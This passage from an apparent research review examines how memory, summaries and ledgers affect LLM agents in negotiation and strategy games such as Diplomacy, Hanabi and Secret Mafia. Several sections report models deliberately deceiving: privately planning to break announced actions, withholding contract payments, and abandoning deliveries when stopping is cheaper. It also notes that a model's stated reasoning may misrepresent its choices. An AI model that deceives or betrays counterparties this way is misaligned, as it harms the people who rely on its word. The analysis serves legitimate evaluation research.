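The researchers also ran games in which the harness cleared one agent's context after every round. Averaged over the three levels of conflict between the agents' goals, the share of rounds with the best joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini, but rose by about 4 for Claude. Claude usually sent more of its available messages, which may have let it rebuild the missing background each time.

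These averages combine opposite effects. With its context cleared, Qwen did worse when the two agents' goals conflicted, but its share of best results rose from 38% to 50% when the goals were fully compatible. Pairs that remembered the previous round often repeated a mediocre split (31 of 51 opportunities, compared with 5 of 24 after a reset).

The reset also changed more than memory, because the prompt told agents that they faced a different opponent each round, which is itself a reason to negotiate differently. Each model played only about 240 rounds per condition, so even the drop of 7.7 points is less than two standard errors. The reset couldn't have made agents forget the current round's deal, because the harness cleared the context only between rounds.

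### Evidence of intent

The order of events can show that a broken promise was deliberate. In *When Agents Lie*, each agent writes a private plan, announces an action to the group and then acts. If the plan already contains the action that later contradicts the announcement, the announcement was false when the agent made it, so forgetting can't explain the broken promise.

Three models played six games of 10 rounds each. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned privately over 90% of their deviations from what they announced. For GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, the share was at least 96% in two games. In one, diners split the bill, so each is tempted to order something expensive. In the other, El Farol, going to a bar is worthwhile only if few others go.

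These are shares of deviations, not of all announcements, and they come from the conditions where deception was most common. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another, so evidence of intent in one game doesn't establish intent in the next. The agents also acted right after their announcements, and intent could explain a smaller share of broken promises in a game where an agent has to remember a promise for several turns.

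Asking an agent for a private plan might itself encourage scheming. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. They classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, compared with 21.65% when the agents competed. Agents with the same goals usually have little to gain from deceiving one another, so some of these messages may have been mistakes. A false message is therefore weak evidence of a motive to deceive.

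Keeping the agreement visible to the agents is a more direct way to rule out forgetting. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts over 11 weeks. A customer pays in some weeks, and a supplier buys ingredients and delivers meals in the others. Both can see the contract and the record of payments and deliveries throughout.

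Against a program that kept to the contract as long as its partner did, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games as a customer. It typically withheld the last payment once all the meals had arrived. As suppliers, Claude broke the contract in 41.7% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 28.9% and Gemini in 16.1%. In one game, Claude delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped because it had calculated that stopping was cheaper.

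In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues judged 93.6% of the customers' breaches deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. A customer only has to pay on time, while a supplier has to plan around changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Many supplier breaches may therefore result from poor planning or bad luck, but they can't result from a missing contract.

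Breaches also didn't become rarer when the contracts were easier to fulfill, but they did become rarer when the researchers added to the prompt that unilateral breaches were prohibited or that the agents would deal with the same partner again. With these additions, agents broke 2.8% to 13.1% of contracts. The models could evidently keep to a contract, but the original prompt had told them only to maximize their own payoff. Some of the drop may still come from better attention, because a rule against breaches also reminds the agent to reread the contract.

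### Knowledge that agents don't use

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, measured how much agents lose by not using what they know. Five parties negotiate over a project, and one secretly wants the talks to fail. A deal needs four votes to pass. The same parties meet in 20 negotiations, and each agent carries forward only a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party, not the transcripts. These scores are a very small opponent record, which researchers can check easily because they know who the saboteur is.

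The agents usually gave the saboteur the lowest score within a few games. But when the harness showed them the scores without advice, they didn't reach significantly more deals than agents without scores. The researchers then gave the agents the same scores along with advice on how to use them in proposals and votes. They call the possible improvement the trust-agreement gap:

$$\Delta = \sup_{I'} \alpha(T, I') - \alpha(T, I)$$

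Here $T$ stands for the trust scores, $I$ for the instructions and $\alpha$ for the probability of a deal. The first term is the best result the model could achieve with those scores under any instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, so each experiment gives only a lower bound.

With one hard bargainer and three more flexible honest parties, Grok-4.1-Fast reached deals at these rates:

| What the agents received | Negotiations ending in a deal |
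|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Their own scores, no advice | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| The same scores, with advice | 61.5% to 66.0% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with advice | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with advice | 55.5% |

Across three ways of calculating the scores, advice raised the rate by 16.5 to 30.5 points, although the memory was identical. With the same advice, the real scores also did better than uniform scores, so their content mattered. The lead over random scores was smaller, at 6 to 10.5 points, so the advice may have helped somewhat even when the scores were useless.

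The effect didn't hold across settings and models. With two hard bargainers, the same change added only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash showed no clear gain from advice in either setting, although it too could identify the saboteur.

Sarker and colleagues also found agents that used a score but reasoned badly from it. One agent concluded that a party it distrusted would reject the deal, so the deal would fail whatever the agent did. But a deal needed only four of the five votes, so the saboteur couldn't block one alone.

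The card game Hanabi rules out betrayal as an explanation, because all the players share one score, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, which they must work out from limited hints. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) compared agents that received a complete list of what each card could be with agents that had to keep the list themselves. Each turn, the second group saw their previous notes and rewrote them, much like a rolling summary.

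Average scores fell by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for o3. Newer models have since replaced all four. The drop reflects both bad notes and the extra work the agents had to do on each turn.

A smaller test suggests that agents can also ignore a correct list of deductions. Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deal 10 times with each of several prompts. When the researchers removed the supplied deductions from one prompt, the average score rose from 14.5 to 15.4. With a different prompt, which supplied the deductions and told the model to calculate probabilities from them, the model averaged 16.1. With so few games, these differences may be due to chance, but they fit the finding about trust scores.

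### Replaying the same decision

Researchers can isolate the effect of memory by holding the model fixed and changing only what it remembers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for whole tasks in *MEMGYM*. They ran the same model with and without a memory method and reported the difference as a "memory-isolated" score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.8% of coding tasks both with and without summaries. With summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 50.0% to 58.7% on customer service conversations, where earlier commitments exist only in the dialogue.

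That improvement is less certain than it looks. In another comparison on what appear to be the same 288 conversations, Haiku scored 57.6% without the memory method, so the two baselines differ by almost as much as the reported gain. Xu and colleagues also point out that the score doesn't measure memory as a separate ability, because memory changes the agent's later actions. Those actions in turn change the situations the agent faces.

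Replaying a single decision avoids this problem. Min and colleagues did so with MiniMax-M3 at points shortly after a compaction. They gave the model four versions of the past, each followed by the same later events. In the Burgundy example, the versions would be:

- the full record
- the winter summary, followed by the spring messages word for word
- the new summary, which combines the winter summary with the spring messages
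- the winter summary alone, with the spring messages left out

They sampled 24 next actions for each version and didn't carry any of them out. They then measured how far the choices were from those made with the full record, using the total variation distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

Here $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the shares of samples in which the model chose action $a$ under the two versions. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the choices never overlap. Two batches of 24 samples will differ by chance even if the contexts are the same. With two equally likely actions, the average distance would be about 0.12, so the researchers corrected for this.

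The distance was 0.149 with the recent events included word for word, 0.233 with the new summary, and 0.289 with the recent events left out. Leaving the events out increased the distance by 0.140, and using the summary instead reduced that increase by 0.056, so on this scale the summary retained about 40% of the recent events' influence.

A distance shows that the model chose differently, not that it chose worse. Min and colleagues also say that their tests don't fully separate omitted facts, distorted progress and poor use of what remained. For a promise, a researcher can do better by counting how often the agent keeps it and by changing one fact at a time:

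1. *Probe the memory.* Search the agent's summary for the promise and each of its terms. Then ask the same model, in a separate call, what France owes Germany. The answer must stay out of the game, because the question is itself a reminder.
2. *Replay the order.* Keep the position and instructions the same, and sample orders with the summary and with the full record.
3. *Restore only the missing fact.* Add the promise to the summary and sample again. As a control, add an unrelated true sentence of the same length, in case any new sentence would change the order.
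4. *Repeat the test.* Use other promises, turns and models, since one decision may be unusual.

### A worked example

Suppose four French agents have each left an army in Burgundy. A researcher replays each agent's decision 24 times under five conditions and counts the orders that withdraw the army. All the numbers are invented.

| Agent's summary | Full record | Summary as written | Promise added, corrected or repeated | Unrelated sentence added | Reminder to check promises |
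|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no mention of Burgundy | 21 | 6 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| B: "France will leave Picardy empty" | 21 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| C: correct promise | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| D: correct promise | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Agent A had lost the promise but still withdraws in 6 of 24 replays, because an agent can keep a forgotten promise by accident. Adding the promise raises this to 19, while adding the unrelated sentence makes almost no difference. The rise is 54 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12, so 24 samples are enough to detect an effect this large, but not a difference of 10 points.

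The researcher can also estimate what share of A's broken promises the omission explains. If $b_s$ is the rate of broken promises with the summary and $b_r$ the rate with the promise restored, the share is

$$\frac{b_s - b_r}{b_s} = \frac{18/24 - 5/24}{18/24} \approx 72\%$$

This assumes that restoring the promise never leads A to break it when A would otherwise have kept it. The other 28% would need a different explanation, such as an attack that A would have made anyway. The estimate applies to this decision over many replays, so it can't prove why A gave its order in the actual game.

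Agent B's results look much like A's, and only B's summary shows that the promise was recorded incorrectly rather than omitted. Reminding B to check its promises doesn't help, because it then checks the incorrect version.

Agents C and D both had an accurate account of the promise, and neither does much better with the full record. When reminded to check the promise, C usually withdraws, so it had probably overlooked it, but D still attacks. If D wrote in its private plan, "Germany expects us to leave, so Munich will be open", that is strong evidence of deliberate betrayal. Without such a plan, D may have attacked because it believed Germany had already pulled out of the deal. A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent what led to its choice, so the replays and the plan are more convincing together than either is alone.

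The five conditions take 120 model calls per decision, or 6,000 for a sample of 50 broken promises. Yao and colleagues have published their games, including the agents' private reasoning, so other researchers could start with the 492 rounds that Gemini labeled. Those agents already had the current round's conversation in their context, so the useful test would be to repeat the agreed split, or add a reminder, just before the purchase.

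For agent A, the researcher would still need to find out why the promise was missing. They could rerun the step in which A wrote its summary, 24 times with A's private plan to attack Germany in the context and 24 times without it. Suppose the promise appears in 20 of the summaries written without the plan, but in only 8 of those written with it. The plan would then be the main reason for the omission, and A's forgetting would result from its decision to betray Germany.

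## What improves when the lost information is restored

Restoring a missing fact to an agent's memory can help show whether its absence caused the agent's bad play, but only with a control, such as the unrelated sentence used in the replays of the French agents' orders.

Such controls are rare. Two experiments described earlier came close. One gave negotiators random trust scores in place of their own, and the other gave coding agents notes from a different task. Most studies of repairs designed for games change several things at once and then compare the new agent with the old one.

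When restoring a fact doesn't improve play, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have the fact and not use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave bargaining agents information about what their partner wanted. The agents modeled these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals.

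### A ledger of offers

According to *GENEGO*, negotiating agents that run on a single prompt tend to forget past offers, contradict themselves and give ground just to keep the conversation going. GENEGO is an agent with three additional parts:

- *A ledger.* It lists every offer the agent has made or agreed to.
- *A model of the partner.* The agent estimates from the dialogue which of two items the partner would rather have, and does this for many pairs. A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score that best explains such comparisons, turns the answers into a ranking.
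- *A rule for concessions.* A tit-for-tat rule keeps the agent above the value at which it would do better to walk away.

The complete agent averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, versus 19.1 for a strong prompt-only agent (p < 0.001). The abstract omits the language model's name and any result for the ledger alone. The whole gain could come from the concession rule, since an agent that stops giving value away scores more even if its memory is no better. The partner model matched the exact order of preferences on 82% of turns, but the bargaining experiment above suggests that knowing the preferences isn't enough by itself.

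To test the ledger, a researcher could keep the other two parts and swap in an equally long ledger from a different negotiation.

For Diplomacy, a ledger entry has to hold more than an offer. This invented one covers the deal over Burgundy:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | France and Germany |
| France owes | Move the army from Burgundy to Paris and leave Burgundy empty |
| Germany owes | Support the French fleet from Picardy into Belgium with the army in the Ruhr |
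| Condition | If Germany withdraws its support, France may stay in Burgundy |
| Deadline | Spring 1902 orders; neither side owes anything afterwards |
| Status | Germany accepted in round two; orders not yet written |
| Source | France's message in round one, Germany's reply in round two |

Each mistake the French agent made with its one-line summary involved a term that has its own field here. Once the orders are public, the harness can check whether each unit moved as agreed and update the status without asking a model. It still needs the condition to tell a broken promise from one that no longer applied.

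### Linking each deal to its result

In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and market shares once a year for five years. When two countries sign a deal, the software converts it into terms with fixed fields for the parties, the product, the importer and exporter, and the term's type, size and duration. At the end of each quarter, the software calculates how much trade took place. An exporter that has promised more than it can produce has to ration supply among its customers.

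For each deal, an agent called TACTIC records the partner, the proposed terms, whether both sides signed, and what the deal achieved. To plan its next offer, it looks up deals relevant to the same partner and product and favors those that turned out best.

Kong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini in 20 consecutive five-year games against the same type of opponent. In a control version, the agent kept all its parts but lost its records between games. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade balance and trade targets.

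| Agent's records | Games 1–3 | Games 18–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after each game | 58.4 | 65.2 |
| Kept | 58.2 | 73.2 |

This control is better than most because the two versions differ only in what they carry forward. The agent with the reset also improved, by 6.8 points, although it remembered nothing from earlier games. Nearly half of the other agent's 15-point rise may therefore have a cause other than its records, such as easier conditions in the later games, or chance, since there were only three runs. The 8-point gap at the end is a better estimate of what the records added than the 15-point rise.

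The records help the agent choose its next deal. In one example, a country's request to export more vehicles had failed, so in a later game it offered a smaller deal on machinery, which its partner signed. The gap doesn't measure forgotten promises, because signed terms take effect automatically even if a country loses its notes.

TACTIC also lowers its trust in partners whose deals deliver less than expected. An exporter that is short of capacity can deliver less without going back on its word, so even an accurate record of results can lead to a false opponent record.

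### Lessons from other games

Some memories hold lessons about how to play but nothing about the current game. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model play against itself 2,000 times in each of five text games: two negotiation games, two card games and a board game. After each batch, the model reviewed some of the finished games and wrote down lessons. The system merged these lessons into a shared memory bank, tested different prompts in tournaments and kept the best.

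The mean win rate rose from 25.1% to 49.5% for GPT-4o-mini. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 20.9% to 45.0% according to the conference abstract of *MEMO*, or to 44.3% according to the full paper.

These gains don't show what happens when an agent recovers a fact it has lost. One stored lesson was that opponents value resources differently, so it helps to ask about their preferences before making an offer. In Diplomacy, a similar lesson might be "get a promise of support before you withdraw". It would help France negotiate, but it doesn't include what Germany promised this spring.

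Xie and colleagues also tested the memory bank without the tournament, using GPT-4o-mini in three games. The mean win rate rose by 10.4 points, mostly because of the card game Briscola, where the win rate rose from 0.3% to 26.3%. In the other two games it rose by 2 and 3 points. The model reached 30.4% in Briscola with a prompt that only told it to reason step by step, so the low starting point probably had little to do with memory. Combining the bank with the tournament produced a much larger rise of 24.3 points.

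The closest test to an irrelevant-text control moved the prompt and lessons from one game to another. GPT-4o-mini's win rate in a simplified poker game rose by 18.1 points with material learned from poker, and by 9.8 to 25.9 points with material from the other four games. The biggest rise came with material from the board game, which has no cards or betting. Each figure is based on only about 50 games, so the order of these results could be due to chance. Still, much of the benefit in poker seems to come from general advice about following instructions and planning ahead.

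### Training a model to write about an opponent

MemoPilot, the system in *From Player to Master*, writes notes about one opponent. After every game, a memory model reads what happened and rewrites its notes in three parts: an analysis of the opponent, a list of current beliefs, each with a confidence level, and advice for the next game. A separate player model, which never changes, reads the notes and plays.

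The training rewards notes that lead to good results. The memory model plays through several parallel copies of a match, and each set of notes earns the score of the next game minus the average over the copies:

$$A_{i,t} = r_{i,t+1} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_{j,t+1}$$

Here $r_{i,t+1}$ is the score in copy $i$ of the game after the notes, and $G$ is the number of copies. In poker, all the copies use the same cards, so a lucky hand doesn't make bad notes look good.

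The table shows average scores over five games with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the player. In rock-paper-scissors, the score is rounds won minus rounds lost in a six-round game. In poker, it is the number of chips won or lost.

| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier games | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full history of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes by untrained Qwen2.5-14B | 0.21 | −0.23 |
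| Notes by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.64 | −0.78 |
| Plan written by experienced people | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| Notes by MemoPilot | 3.28 | 2.03 |

Giving the player the full history of the opponent's moves helped it hardly more than giving it nothing, so missing facts can't explain its poor results. Even the human experts, who had seen a description of the opponent's strategy, wrote plans that helped less than MemoPilot's notes. The player needed an interpretation in a form it could follow.

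All the model-written notes had the same 512-token limit, so a larger memory doesn't explain the trained model's lead. This study controls for length better than most, although notes under the same limit can still differ in length. The task is easier than Diplomacy because each opponent followed a strategy set by the researchers and none made promises.

### Showing an agent its own statements

A player in a hidden-role game can give itself away by contradicting something it said earlier. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition with 944 agents, some of which played Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Werewolf. The team RLGaming gave its Qwen3-8B agent a prompt with a section listing the agent's own past public statements. Another section already contained what the players had said, so the list may have added emphasis more than information.

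The team didn't test the list separately. Its agent won 21.7% of games with a basic prompt and 25.0% with the refined one. When the team added a memory with running guesses about each player's role, the win rate fell to 16.7%. It rose to 45.0% after they fine-tuned the model on games played by the stronger gpt-oss-120B.

The organizers conclude that small models need training before they can use such a memory. Another team, Tungsten, also found that Qwen3-8B played worse when it kept notes between turns. But the percentages are consistent with 60 games per version, in which case RLGaming's drop would be only five games. RLGaming also did not report results for a fine-tuned agent without the memory, so the training may just have made the model a better player.

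A different RLGaming agent, running on GPT-5-nano, comes closer to restoring lost facts. Software read the game messages and listed who was alive, who was dead and which moves were legal. Agents in the competition sometimes got these facts wrong, and in 45 cases a player tried to protect someone who had already been eliminated. With the list, the agent's win rate rose from 52% to 62%. The number of games was probably small here too, since the team's percentages would fit 50 games per version.

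### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

A ledger records the kinds of facts its designer expects to matter. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the agent's next steps to find out what it needs. While one call to the model writes a summary, the agent keeps working with the full history. A judge, which is another call to a language model, then checks whether the summary contains the facts behind the steps the agent took in the meantime and whether it would lead to the same plan. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent starts using it.

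In one example, an agent had to remove some function calls from one file and leave another file alone, but the summary changed this to removing the calls everywhere. The agent's next steps, which were based on the full history, left the second file untouched. The judge looks for this kind of mismatch between the summary and the agent's next steps.

On real software bugs, Qwen3.5-9B solved 20% to 23% of tasks with ordinary compaction and 29% to 31% with Slipstream. The gains were smaller in web searches. On the coding tasks, Chen and colleagues also tested a version that let the agent keep working while the summary was being written but accepted every summary unchecked. Its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary compaction, so the gain came from checking and repairing the summaries. The judge rejected fewer than one in ten summaries, but a run contains several, and one bad summary can be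 enough to ruin the run.

This could work in Diplomacy if the French agent wrote its spring orders from the full talks while another call summarized the talks. The orders would move the army out of Burgundy, and the judge would notice if the summary didn't explain the move. A promise for the fall would be harder to protect, because nothing in the spring orders depends on it. In the coding and search tasks, most summary errors affected the agent within three steps, but a promise may not matter until several turns later.

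### Training the agent to act as if it remembered

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, train a model to write summaries that leave its later behavior unchanged. This is close to the definition of a sufficient summary, except that it concerns what the agent would do with the full history, which isn't always the best action. The training penalizes the difference between the two sets of choices, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

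$$D = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of an action with the summary, and $q(a)$ is its probability with the full history. Suppose France would withdraw from Burgundy 90% of the time with the full history. The divergence is about 0.01 if it withdraws 85% of the time with the summary, and about 1.03 if it withdraws 30% of the time. RECAP applies the formula to each token the agent writes.

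The penalty trains the model in two ways. It rewards summaries that cause little change, and it trains the agent, when it has only the summary, to choose what it would have chosen with the full history. Earlier methods such as CompactionRL reward only success at the task. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B:

| Training | Web search | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
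| Plus reward for summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Plus training of later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Plus both | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Rewarding better summaries did little unless the agent also learned to act on them. As with MemoPilot, the quality of a memory depends on the agent that reads it. The gain in web search is somewhat uncertain, because the combined method's accuracy varied by several points between evaluation runs.

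Neither Slipstream nor RECAP includes a test in a strategic game. Both judge a summary by whether the agent behaves as it would with the full history. If France would have broken its promise even with the complete transcript, a summary that led it to break the same promise would pass.

### What the repairs cost

The sample ledger entry takes up roughly 120 tokens. If France made one deal per turn with each of its six rivals, then after ten years of two turns each it would have 120 entries, or about 14,000 tokens, to reread at every decision. The harness could archive expired deals to save space, but those deals are also France's evidence of who kept their word.

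Other repairs do most of their computing before the game or alongside it. MEMO used an average of 91,000 output tokens to optimize its prompts and lessons for a game. Slipstream cut total running time by 11% to 40% because the agent no longer had to wait for its summaries, but it needs spare computing capacity to run the calls in parallel.

Fixed fields also miss anything their designer didn't foresee. In TradeWar, two countries can agree on broad language about market access that the software can't convert into a tariff or a market share, so the agreement has no effect. A Diplomacy ledger with fields only for moves and supports would have no place for "I'll keep England busy" or "I'll tell you if Italy contacts me". A free-text field would solve this, but the model would again have to decide what to write down.

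A wrong entry in a ledger can do more lasting harm than a wrong line in a summary. Suppose the agent records France's offer as accepted when Germany only said it sounded interesting. A rolling summary might drop the mistake in a later rewrite, while a ledger presents it as a fact every turn. The source field helps only if the harness keeps the original messages and the agent checks them.

Automatic corrections can also lose information. When two lessons in MEMO's memory bank contradict each other, the system deletes both. That may be sensible for general advice, but in a ledger the same rule could delete both Germany's acceptance and its later withdrawal, leaving France with no record of the deal.

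### What an arena score measures when the harness helps

Even when all models play under the same memory rules, a model's Diplomacy score depends partly on how well it keeps records. If the harness supplies an accurate ledger, the score depends more on how the model uses the facts.

In Secret Mafia, RLGaming's agent on Qwen3-8B came first among the small models. It made an invalid move in only 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent made one in 129, and 61 games ended in a forfeit because of an opponent's error. A harness that listed the living players and the legal moves would prevent many of these errors. This would raise the scores of the agents that make them without improving their reasoning about who is in the mafia.

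The harness can also make an agent look more cooperative than it is. In the competition's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the software replaced every invalid answer with "cooperate". The Diplomacy harness also substitutes a default move, ordering units to hold, but that default can look like a betrayal.

Learned prompts and lessons don't help all models equally. Xie and colleagues gave two other models the prompt and lessons that GPT-4o-mini had learned, then tested them on three games. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which started at about 32%, improved in all three. Grok-4-Fast, run without reasoning, started at about 44%. It improved by 23 points in the negotiation game but lost 6 to 8 points in the two card games. The reported changes imply that the gap between the two models shrank from about 12 points to less than 4.

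An arena could publish two scores for each model, one with an accurate ledger from the harness and one with only the model's own notes. A large gap would suggest that the model loses points through poor records. A small gap could mean that it keeps good notes or ignores the ledger. A researcher would have to replay some of its decisions to find out which.
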